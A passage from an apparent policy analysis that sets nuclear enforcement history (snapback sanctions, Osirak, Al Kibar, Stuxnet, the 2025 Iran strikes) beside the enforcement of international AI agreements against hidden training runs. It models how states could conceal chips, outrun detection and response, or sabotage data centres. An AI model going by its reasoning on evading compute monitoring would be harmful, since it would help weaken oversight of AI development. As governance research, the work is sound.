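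The lack of access does not show that Iran has diverted anything. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities. But inspectors had been unable to make a monthly check for 17 months.

Satellite images have only partly replaced inspections. In early 2026, they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were doing. Inspectors also have no access to a new enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the attacks began that day, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

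A count of AI chips could become outdated in the same way. If monitoring stopped for a year, the parties would know how many chips a state used to have, but not where they were or whether they were training a prohibited model. Moving 10,000 chips to another site would take more work than moving 440 kg of uranium and would leave more evidence, but copying the weights of a partly trained model would leave much less evidence.

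### Sanctions restored in 30 days

The 2015 deal included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions quickly, which diplomats called snapback. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal ended the earlier sanctions resolutions. If one of the remaining parties complained of a serious breach, those resolutions would come back into force after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran from sanctions, as Iran could normally hope they would.

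On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced that they were using the procedure (UN News, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors moved much more slowly over the same period. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and was legally obliged to report this to the Security Council, but had no deadline for doing so. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the Board put off the report at five successive meetings to give Iran more time. The Board voted to report Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. In *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), FDD did not expect Russia or China to support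 new penalties.

| Step | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UN sanctions, from exposure | Natanz made public, August 2002 | December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| First UN sanctions, from referral | IAEA Board reports Iran, February 2006 | December 2006 | 10 months |
| Restored UN sanctions | European announcement, 28 August 2025 | 28 September 2025 | 30 days |
| New report to the Security Council | Finding of non-compliance, 12 June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 months |

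The fairest comparison is between 30 days and ten months, because both periods start with a formal step towards the Security Council. By that measure, the response agreed in advance was about ten times as fast. The governments did not have to renegotiate the sanctions or win the support of Russia and China, which had accepted the procedure in 2015.

The European governments did not start the procedure until Iran had been exceeding the limits for over six years, partly because they hoped to save the deal. By then, the right to restore sanctions was about to expire. The resolution, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set all its provisions to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption date. The governments started the 30-day period about seven weeks before that date. An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay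 by starting the response automatically once inspectors report a violation, but the parties could then no longer overlook a minor one.

The restored sanctions did not stop or offset the violation either. Iran called them "null and void" and said it would suspend the arrangement for resuming inspections that it had made with the IAEA in September 2025. It formally ended that arrangement in November, so the sanctions, though restored quickly, may have made detection harder.

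Sanctions work gradually, by making a programme more expensive and putting pressure on the government behind it. A state that already had 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a repeat of Meta's Llama run long before a trade embargo persuaded it to stop. A procedure agreed in advance could match the 30-day response in the earlier examples only if it ended with the chips switched off.

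## Sabotage and military attack

Other states can use force to shut down a violator's chips without its consent. States have used force several times against nuclear programmes they believed would produce weapons. The table covers four cases: Israel's air raids on reactors in Iraq (Osirak, 1981) and Syria (Al Kibar, 2007), the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

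| Case | From evidence to action | Time to prepare | Delay imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | Almost 6 years from Saddam Hussein's statement about a bomb | Years, alongside diplomacy | Disputed, from none to 15 years |
| Al Kibar | 177 days from firm evidence | About 12 weeks | Syria never rebuilt it, partly because of civil war |
| Stuxnet | About 7 years from the exposure of Natanz | Not public | 12% of centrifuges lost, but enrichment continued |
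| Iran, June 2025 | 1 day from the IAEA's finding, almost 23 years from the exposure of Natanz | Not public | Disputed, from a few months to 2 years |

### How long the attacks took to arrange

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. That September, Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon (Reiter, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*). Israel tried diplomacy and covert action for seven years, while also planning a raid, before it bombed the reactor (Ford, 2005, *Israel’s Attack on Osiraq*). The bombing, on 7 June 1981, took less than 90 seconds.

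Israel could wait because a reactor takes years to build and produces no plutonium until it runs. But it could not wait too long, since bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that an attack is no longer possible by the time it looks legitimate. Covert AI training presents a similar problem, because the other parties may have evidence only of undeclared chips before the run starts, and the violator can copy the model after it ends.

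Al Kibar is closer to a covert training run because Syria hid the reactor. *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (Heller, 2018) reports that in late 2004 Israel began receiving information about foreign experts at the site. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) gives the later dates. Military intelligence noticed the building in the summer of 2006 and judged in November that it was probably nuclear. The head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, disagreed because he thought Syria could not build a reactor. Files from a Syrian official's computer then showed that the building was a reactor, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert received this finding on 13 March 2007.

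Israeli commanders reported in early June that they were ready to strike. Political decisions took up most of the next 13 weeks. Olmert had asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and President George W. Bush did not decline until 13 July. A new Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, rejected the existing plans and asked for others. Then a journalist's question to the Israeli embassy in Washington suggested that the secret had leaked. The security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September, and the aircraft took off that night.

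Once forces are ready, governments can make the final decision within hours. But Israel had a fairly clear deadline because the reactor was due to start at the end of the year. Governments would find it harder to tell how far a hidden training run had progressed.

The gap between a formal finding and an attack was even shorter in 2025, when the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June and Israel attacked the next day. But Israel had been watching the programme for over two decades and must have prepared the attack well before the Board voted, so one day is not a realistic estimate of response time.

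### Whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq

Ford estimates that the raid gave Israel at least five to ten years without an Iraqi nuclear threat. Reiter quotes Barak's 2002 estimate of up to 15 years. But Reiter himself thinks the raid caused no substantial delay, and Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, finds no evidence of one.

Reiter argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce about 1 kg a year, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg, so by these estimates, producing enough for one bomb would have taken anywhere from under eight months to five years. Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked there every day. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, and would have needed extra fuel from France,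 which could have stopped supplying it.

The raid may also have strengthened Iraq's commitment to building a bomb. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and moved out of inspectors' sight. By 1990, the programme's leading physicist expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Reiter thinks the best defence of the raid comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it found much harder. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by then even without the raid, because it had not solved several problems of weapon design.

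In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

Much of the argument against the raid on Osirak depends on the inspectors and French technicians who were already there. A hidden data centre has no such oversight to lose, so attacking it would be easier to justify on these grounds. But an attack could still make the government more determined, leading it to put more money and people into the next site and hide it better.

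Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007 and favoured the attack on Al Kibar, argues that both raids delayed the programmes for much longer than technical estimates would have predicted. But he attributes much of the delay to later events, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Syria's civil war. An attacker cannot count on such events, and they would rarely happen within the few months that matter for a training run.

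### Partial damage in Iran

The Stuxnet worm shows that an attack may achieve little if most of the machines survive. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009 and had disconnected about 1,000 by February 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, note that Iran replaced them. In a later analysis reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, they judged that the worm had slowed the programme but not stopped the stock of enriched uranium from growing. By October 2011, the plant was producing about as much enriched uranium from each kilogram of feed as it had just before the attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

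If sabotage disabled the same 12% of a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s on the first day, a repeat of Meta's Llama run would take about 125 days instead of 110. That delay would help only if another response was already under way.

The damage from the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants is still disputed. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, which leaked within days, that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon said in early July that the delay was one to two years. Outsiders have had little chance to test either figure because Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged plants.

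The disagreement is partly about what to count. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant could take years, but the IAEA cannot account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. If that uranium survived and Iran could still get it, a small plant might be enough to finish enriching it. Israel and the United States attacked again from 28 February 2026, eight months after the first American strikes, so they evidently did not consider the problem solved.

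*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) describes how Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor amid criticism, including from President Reagan. Yadlin calls the policy of attacking such nuclear programmes the Begin Doctrine, but warned in 2018 that it might not work indefinitely. Iran's centrifuges were easier to disperse, hide and protect than a reactor. AI chips are similar, because a violator can divide them among several buildings.

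### What an interruption does to a training run

Destroying a reactor can undo years of construction, but merely stopping a training run erases little of its progress. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other information needed to resume training. Meta's run lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average.

If a recent checkpoint survives, the delay has three parts:

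delay = training time since that checkpoint + downtime + extra time caused by lost chips

If an attack permanently removes a share f of the chips, it delays the run by the remaining training time multiplied by f ÷ (1 − f). The table applies this formula to a 110-day run on 10,000 H100s that is attacked on day 60, with 50 days of training left. It ignores the few minutes or hours of training lost since the last checkpoint.

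| Damage on day 60 | Delay |
|---|---|
| No power for 1 day | 1 day |
| No power for 30 days | 30 days |
| 12% of chips lost, as with the centrifuges at Natanz | 7 days |
| Half the chips lost | 50 days |
| Three-quarters of the chips lost | 150 days |
| All chips lost, with no replacements | The run cannot resume |

An attack later in the run achieves less. Losing half the chips on day 100 would add only ten days, and by then the latest checkpoint might be good enough to use.

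Lasting delay therefore depends on destroying what the violator cannot replace, which includes the chips if supply controls work. Power and cooling equipment may also be hard to replace quickly, particularly for an operator trying to avoid attention. Staff and knowledge usually survive an attack on a building. Iraq's scientists kept working after the attack on Osirak, and an AI team would still have its data, software and training recipe.

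Unnoticed sabotage could set training back further than a power cut, because the fault would affect the checkpoints too. If the operator discovered after 40 days that training had gone wrong at the start, it would lose all 40 days. But the other parties could not easily tell whether the sabotage had worked, so they would find it hard to rely on it as their only response.

### Repair times after the attacks in the Gulf

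The war that began on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence on how long a damaged data centre stays out of service. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services were down and that customers had begun reporting failures on 1 March. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report describing the strike in the UAE as the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

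The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to suppress fires caused more damage, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026). Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. Its public status page still listed services as disrupted on 24 March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Amazon had last updated the page on 3 March, so the page is weak evidence of when any particular building returned to service. By 24 March, drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain sites a second time.

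If the outage did last from 1 to 24 March, the same loss of power would extend a 110-day training run to about 133 days. The delay would help the other parties but would not end the run. It could matter more for an 11-day run, which would then take over a month.

These sites served ordinary cloud customers, so they are only loosely comparable to a training cluster. Amazon could also shift work to other regions and advised its customers to do the same. Spare capacity nearby still did not prevent the outage. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates at once, so backup plans designed for the loss of one group failed. A violator with a single hidden site could not move its work elsewhere. It might also take longer than Amazon to get parts and repair crews, because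 every purchase could help others find the site.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

An attack would be unnecessary if the threat of one kept states from starting a prohibited run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such deterrence is already emerging and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seems close to dominating its rivals through AI, or to losing control of its AI, threatens their survival, so they would disable its project before it succeeded. A state that expects this has less reason to pursue the project.

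Their proposed sequence of responses becomes more severe at each step:

1. **Espionage:** a state collects information about a rival's project.
2. **Covert sabotage:** it secretly degrades the training or makes the equipment less reliable.
3. **Overt cyberattack:** it visibly disrupts a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
4. **Physical attack:** it strikes the data centre or the power plant.
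5. **Wider hostilities:** it attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because the earlier steps are fairly easy. They are sceptical of voluntary pauses and argue that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats threatened sabotage as one way to keep AI capabilities low, and says it may be the default. It adds that the threat alone could lead countries to police themselves, but they could also end up carrying out increasingly severe attacks.

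The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for this, and expect the threat to persuade states to accept inspections as well. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, to protect its secrets. This approach is reasonable for a known project, but it offers much less against a data centre that nobody has found, because rivals would not know where to inspect or attack.

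A state could also try to protect its chips by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the project during construction, and hackers and disloyal insiders would remain a threat afterwards. But the time and cost estimates are for the world's largest supercomputers, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller underground site is much easier to cool. A stock of 10,000 H100s needs about 7 MW for its chips, so cost is a far weaker objection to hiding a stock that could repeat Meta's run.

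The risk of escalation is harder to dismiss. In the four nuclear cases, the attackers struck countries that had no nuclear weapons, and Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981. Israel stayed silent after bombing Al Kibar, which let the Syrian government avoid retaliating. Reiter quotes a US general's warning that North Korea would respond to a similar strike by invading the South. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not attack. An American strike on a Chinese data centre today, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be at least as dangerous.

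Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to agree in advance on what each step means, so that none mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. Barnett suspects that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would leave too little deterrence. But he adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules.

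The threat also needs a clear trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare data centres that merely serve consumers and act against "destabilizing" projects, but they list defining escalation thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. An agreement could help by limiting the size of training runs or banning undeclared clusters, since such rules are easier to apply than a judgement about whether a project is destabilising.

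Covert sabotage has another drawback as a deterrent because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. This helps an attacker avoid blame, but a state that attributes the sabotage to bad luck learns nothing about the threat. A suspicious government could also mistake routine failures, like those in Meta's run, for an attack.

### Whether an attack could come in time

The table compares possible response times with three repeats of Meta's Llama run: an 11-day run on 100,000 H100s, a 37-day run on 10,000 H100s after a year of threefold algorithmic progress, and a 110-day run on 10,000 H100s without that progress. Each entry is the number of days the other parties have to reach a finding and still stop the run before it ends.

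| Response time | 11-day run | 37-day run | 110-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 days, from firm evidence to attack at Al Kibar | None | None | None |
| 84 days, for Israel's forces to be ready | None | None | 26 days |
| 36 days, from the August cabinet meeting to the attack | None | 1 day | 74 days |
| 7 days, an illustration with plans and authority in place | 4 days | 30 days | 103 days |

At a detection rate of 1% a day, an 84-day response would give a 23% chance of stopping the 110-day run. A seven-day response would raise that to 64%, but would give only a 26% chance of stopping the 37-day run, because detection would usually come too late.

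The comparison may overstate how long preparation takes. Israel also had to prepare for a possible war with Syria, a year after a costly conflict in Lebanon. A stronger state with forces already in the region might be ready sooner. But Syria was a weak opponent, and attacking a major power would require much more preparation and probably more debate.

Before anyone finds a violation, governments could agree on what evidence is sufficient, who may authorise each type of response and which allies to consult. Decisions like these took up much of the second half of the Al Kibar timeline. Governments cannot plan in the same detail for a site they have not located, so some preparation would still have to wait until they find it.

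The parties have longer to respond if they find the site before training begins. Israel attacked both reactors before they began operating, and a hidden data centre could likewise be vulnerable while its owner was still installing chips.

### Acting on a false finding

A quick response leaves less time to check the evidence. Suppose governments investigate 200 suspicious buildings, of which 20 contain prohibited training. If the investigation correctly identifies 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 180, it produces 18 true findings and nine false ones, so a third of any attacks based on those findings would hit innocent sites.

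A second investigation with the same accuracy and independent evidence would cut the share of false findings to under 3%, but about two more real violations would be missed. If it took 30 days and the response took another seven, a 37-day training run would be complete by the time the response ended. Two agencies relying on the same informant would probably make the same mistake, so the improvement could be smaller.

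The debate over Al Kibar shows how one false finding can slow the response to a real violation. Wertman reports that Bush was reluctant to act partly because the United States had not found the weapons it expected in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The CIA also doubted Israel's reports. Before committing to an attack, Olmert had a separate team of experts check the evidence, and they confirmed that the site was a reactor. According to NTI, a US nuclear security organisation, Syria denied the allegation even after the attack, and the public case against it emerged mainly through official leaks.

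Unlike Syria's reactor, which closely resembled one in North Korea, a data centre used for prohibited training would have no recognisable design. Destroying the wrong data centre could kill people and cut off essential services. It could also give the accused country a reason to leave the agreement, after which it could train openly.

This risk is a reason to prefer responses that governments can reverse. If a site loses power for a week and investigators turn out to be wrong about it, its owner can restart the work and claim compensation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together. These could enforce a pause at a declared site during an inquiry, but the owner of an undeclared site would not have installed one.

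## Two proposed AI agreements and the time each leaves

If an agreement makes breakout slow, governments have more time to check their evidence before they use force. Two detailed proposals aim to provide that time. Researchers at MIRI propose banning large training runs and much AI research, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project proposes letting AI development continue slowly under joint American and Chinese regulation. It expects any hidden project to have too few chips to overtake the monitored ones.

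### What 16 chips could do

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 FLOP, and also limit chips. Under a coalition led by the United States and China, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

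The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach each training limit.

| Size of run | 16-bit, full peak speed | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days | 9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

A small company could therefore pass the lower limit in under three weeks, using chips it may legally keep without inspection. If a response takes 30 days, nobody could stop that run once it had begun. The harm would probably be small, because the run would be a hundredth of the size the proposal bans.

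Sixteen H100 chips would need years to break the ban itself. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run longer than 10.9 months is not worth starting, and in that time the chips can do about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half of the compute used to train GPT-3.

But the same threefold improvement would soon make the chip limit too high. The MIRI researchers point out that the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold every year. The limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case.

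A sudden advance could be more dangerous than steady progress because the parties would have little warning. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shorten the five-year run on 16 chips to about eight months.

### How the proposal lengthens breakout

The proposal's ban on research towards superintelligence would help to prevent such advances. *An International Agreement* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which makes the ban easier to check. Inspectors would also make sure that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods, such as those on a published list. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence of banned research, so the parties could discover a secret programme before its final run.

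The low training limits also leave a violator with more work to do. If a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer that has complied so far has no experience with runs larger than 1/500 of that, and would have to do any larger experiments on its hidden chips. At leading companies, experiments and other research cost several times as much as the final runs, so this preparatory work could take much longer than the final run.

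A lower limit stays useful for longer, too. With a threefold gain each year, the compute needed for that capability would take 5.7 years to fall below 10^24 FLOP, but only 1.5 years to fall below 10^26 FLOP.

One objection is that the limits are too low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the limits would prohibit training similar models, although anyone can already download these two. The MIRI researchers answer that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. The parties could change the limits later.

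This is a good reason for caution, but low limits make enforcement harder. If anyone with 17 H100s needs a monitored site, inspectors must deal with many more harmless owners and check more false leads. The limit on training runs also leaves little time by itself for detection and response once a violator has many hidden chips, since 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

The MIRI researchers would therefore have the coalition find existing chips as well as track new ones. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to people who say existing chips hardly matter because new production will soon outnumber them. Ten thousand hidden H100s can repeat Meta's Llama run in 110 days whether they are 1% of the world's stock or 0.01%.

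### If a party leaves openly

*An International Agreement* also considers the opposite objection, that its proposal is too permissive because it lets AI chips continue to exist. A state could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days. The other parties would know about the violation from the first day but would have less than five months to stop it.

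Decommissioning the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them would leave far more time. The MIRI researchers think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose the more permissive agreement because it lets people keep using today's AI models. They are optimistic that strong verification and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a state that tried to break out.

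The history of enforcement is less encouraging. The United States took 19 months to conclude firmly that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated a treaty, and six years to conclude the same about the 9M729 missile. Governments would not need such a finding if a country left the agreement openly, but they would still have to agree on sanctions or force within five months. The MIRI proposal may be too slow because it starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leaves stronger measures for later.

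Countries outside the agreement could also shorten the time available. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want nearly every country to join, and propose restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that do not.

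### How many chips Plan A would miss

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as part of AI 2040, a scenario of how governments might manage the arrival of superintelligence. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each could take time to make its systems safe without fearing the other would race ahead.

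Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the governments would count chips. All the companies and factories that make chips are in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. Both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

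The group's model of covert projects also estimates how many chips China could hide if it began diverting them a year before the deal, assuming that both the Chinese diversion and the American search are competent. China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate of the hidden stock, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario instead assumes about 500,000.

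These figures are easier to compare as shares of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029.

| H100-equivalents | What the figure describes | Share of 200 million | Time for a Grok 4-sized run at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | All untracked chips, if 98.5% are tracked | 1.5% | 5 days |
| 2.8 million | Upper end of the interval for Chinese diversion | 1.4% | 5 days |
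| 1.5 million | Median hidden stock, before detection | 0.75% | 10 days |
| 500,000 | Hidden stock in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 29 days |
| 200,000 | Lower end of the interval for Chinese diversion | 0.1% | 73 days |

The 98.5% figure and the median are compatible. An untracked chip could belong to a small owner or be missing from old records, rather than be part of a covert project. The world's stock might also be smaller when the deal begins, and 1.5% of 100 million would be 1.5 million. The figure of 500,000 is an assumption for one storyline and is well inside the 80% interval. It is not the number left after inspectors have found the other million.

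A violator would need more time than the shortest durations in the table, because very large clusters use their chips less efficiently. But the 29-day run is roughly feasible, and it would end before a 30-day response could stop it.

Hiding so many chips would be difficult. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 220 MW, and 1.5 million would need about 655 MW, at the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for one large Google site in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so hiding even 500,000 would take five sites of that size. But they also expected about a million of the world's chips to remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. The AI Futures Project's numbers are therefore high but not absurd for a government that prepares in advance.

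### Why a month-long run could still mean a slow programme

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to progress very slowly, even though its stock of chips could repeat Grok 4's training in a month. That run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest known in mid-2025. The group is considering how long the project would take to gain a decisive advantage, which would require capabilities that nobody has reached before. By 2029, the monitored companies in the scenario would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research alone, 200 times as many as the covert project.

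Suppose monitored developers needed 10 million H100-equivalents for 100 days to train a model at the new frontier, a run about 70 times the size of Grok 4's. The same run would take 2,000 days, or five and a half years, on the hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would also be needed for the research leading up to the run.

The AI Futures Project reasons that compute is a key driver of research progress. How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how quickly the returns to compute diminish. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. The table applies this to the 18-month research programme in his baseline, assuming the programme takes that long with all 100 million H100-equivalents. The last column uses the cube root instead, which means returns diminish faster.

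| Hidden stock | Share of monitored research compute | Programme length, square root | Programme length, cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 21 years | 9 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 12 years | 6 years |
| 3 million | 3% | 9 years | 5 years |

Since Plan A postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, it works only if a hidden programme would take about a decade or more. The calculation gives at least that long for the two smaller stocks under the square-root assumption, but not if returns diminish faster. The estimate also falls if the 18-month figure describes a single leading developer with fewer chips. If that developer had 20 million chips, a hidden programme with 500,000 would take about nine and a half years.

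Even weak detection is useful against a long programme. With a detection rate of 1% a month and a four-month response, the other parties would have about a 92% chance of stopping a 21-year programme and a 76% chance of stopping a 12-year one. They would have no chance of stopping a 29-day training run once it had started. The argument for Plan A therefore depends heavily on the claim that one run is not enough. If a single model of Grok 4's size could do serious harm or most of the remaining research, the other parties would have almost no time to detect the run and respond.

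It also depends on detection remaining possible. The detection rate could fall close to zero once the hidden sites were built and the staff had kept the secret for several years. A 21-year programme would then give the other parties little more chance of detecting it than a five-year one.

### If the hidden project gets the algorithms

The hidden project could learn methods from monitored developers through publications, espionage or staff who had worked for both, so it would not have to make every discovery itself.

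The 2,000-day run shows how much this could matter. The table gives the earliest date by which a violator with 500,000 H100-equivalents could match the new frontier model, if it waits for better methods whenever that would let it finish sooner. The chance of detecting the violation in time again assumes a detection rate of 1% a month and a four-month response.

| Yearly algorithmic gain that reaches the hidden project | Earliest finish | Chance of a timely finding |
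|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | 46% |
| 2× | 3.4 years | 31% |
| 3× | 2.5 years | 23% |
| 10× | 1.5 years | 13% |

Even the first row assumes that the violator has the methods used to train the frontier model. Copying the result would then take five and a half years, compared with 21 years for the research programme under the square-root assumption. Protecting the original training methods could therefore matter more than slowing later improvements.

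The AI Futures Project tries to reduce leakage by making progress depend on chips. Under Plan A, monitored developers would build many more data centres while governments heavily limited algorithmic progress. A hundred million chips would be harder for a covert project to steal than a training method.

Plan A's openness partly works against this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post quoted a requirement that research ideas be "totally transparent to the public". Outsiders could then judge the risks and spot dangerous work, but a hidden project could read the same papers. The commenter proposed restricting publication instead, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons and military radar, and letting only researchers with security clearances see advanced work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers can say would probably make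 it harder for the public to assess AI risks and companies' safety claims. He was open to stricter rules if governments supported them and found ways to limit that harm.

Secrecy would not solve the problem between the two main parties. Another commenter pointed out that if Chinese officials worked in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, both governments would learn of any very efficient method. Each could then run it in secret. Both would keep to the deal only if they were too worried about losing control of such a system to build it, even unnoticed.

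Another objection is that a small laboratory might find a completely new approach that needs few chips. One commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar figure, but their results provide little evidence about an approach nobody has invented yet.

### Research done by AI systems

The hidden project can look less dangerous than it is when compared with the monitored sector. A critic of Plan A argues that about 10^15 operations per second (one petaFLOP per second) is enough to run the equivalent of a human brain. An H100 runs at about that speed at 16-bit precision. If the critic is right and AI systems used computing power as efficiently as people do, 500,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 500,000 people who never sleep.

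That would be more than ten times the number of people who can currently contribute to frontier research, which MIRI estimates to be in the tens of thousands. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the hidden project would need many of its chips for experiments. Even so, a project 200 times smaller than its monitored competitors could be larger than the whole field of human researchers.

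A large monitored sector protects against a hidden project only if it stays ahead. Under Plan A, governments would prevent the monitored sector from using much of its compute to advance AI capabilities. The hidden project would have no such limits, so it could catch up even with far fewer chips. The monitored sector could speed up, but only after someone detected the hidden project or a government decided to leave the deal.

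The AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated most AI research. In its scenario, the deal starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the group thinks an even earlier start would be safer. The MIRI researchers also want to start early, partly because they think large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet. There would be less to find if an agreement began before governments built any.

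### Chips left ready for a race

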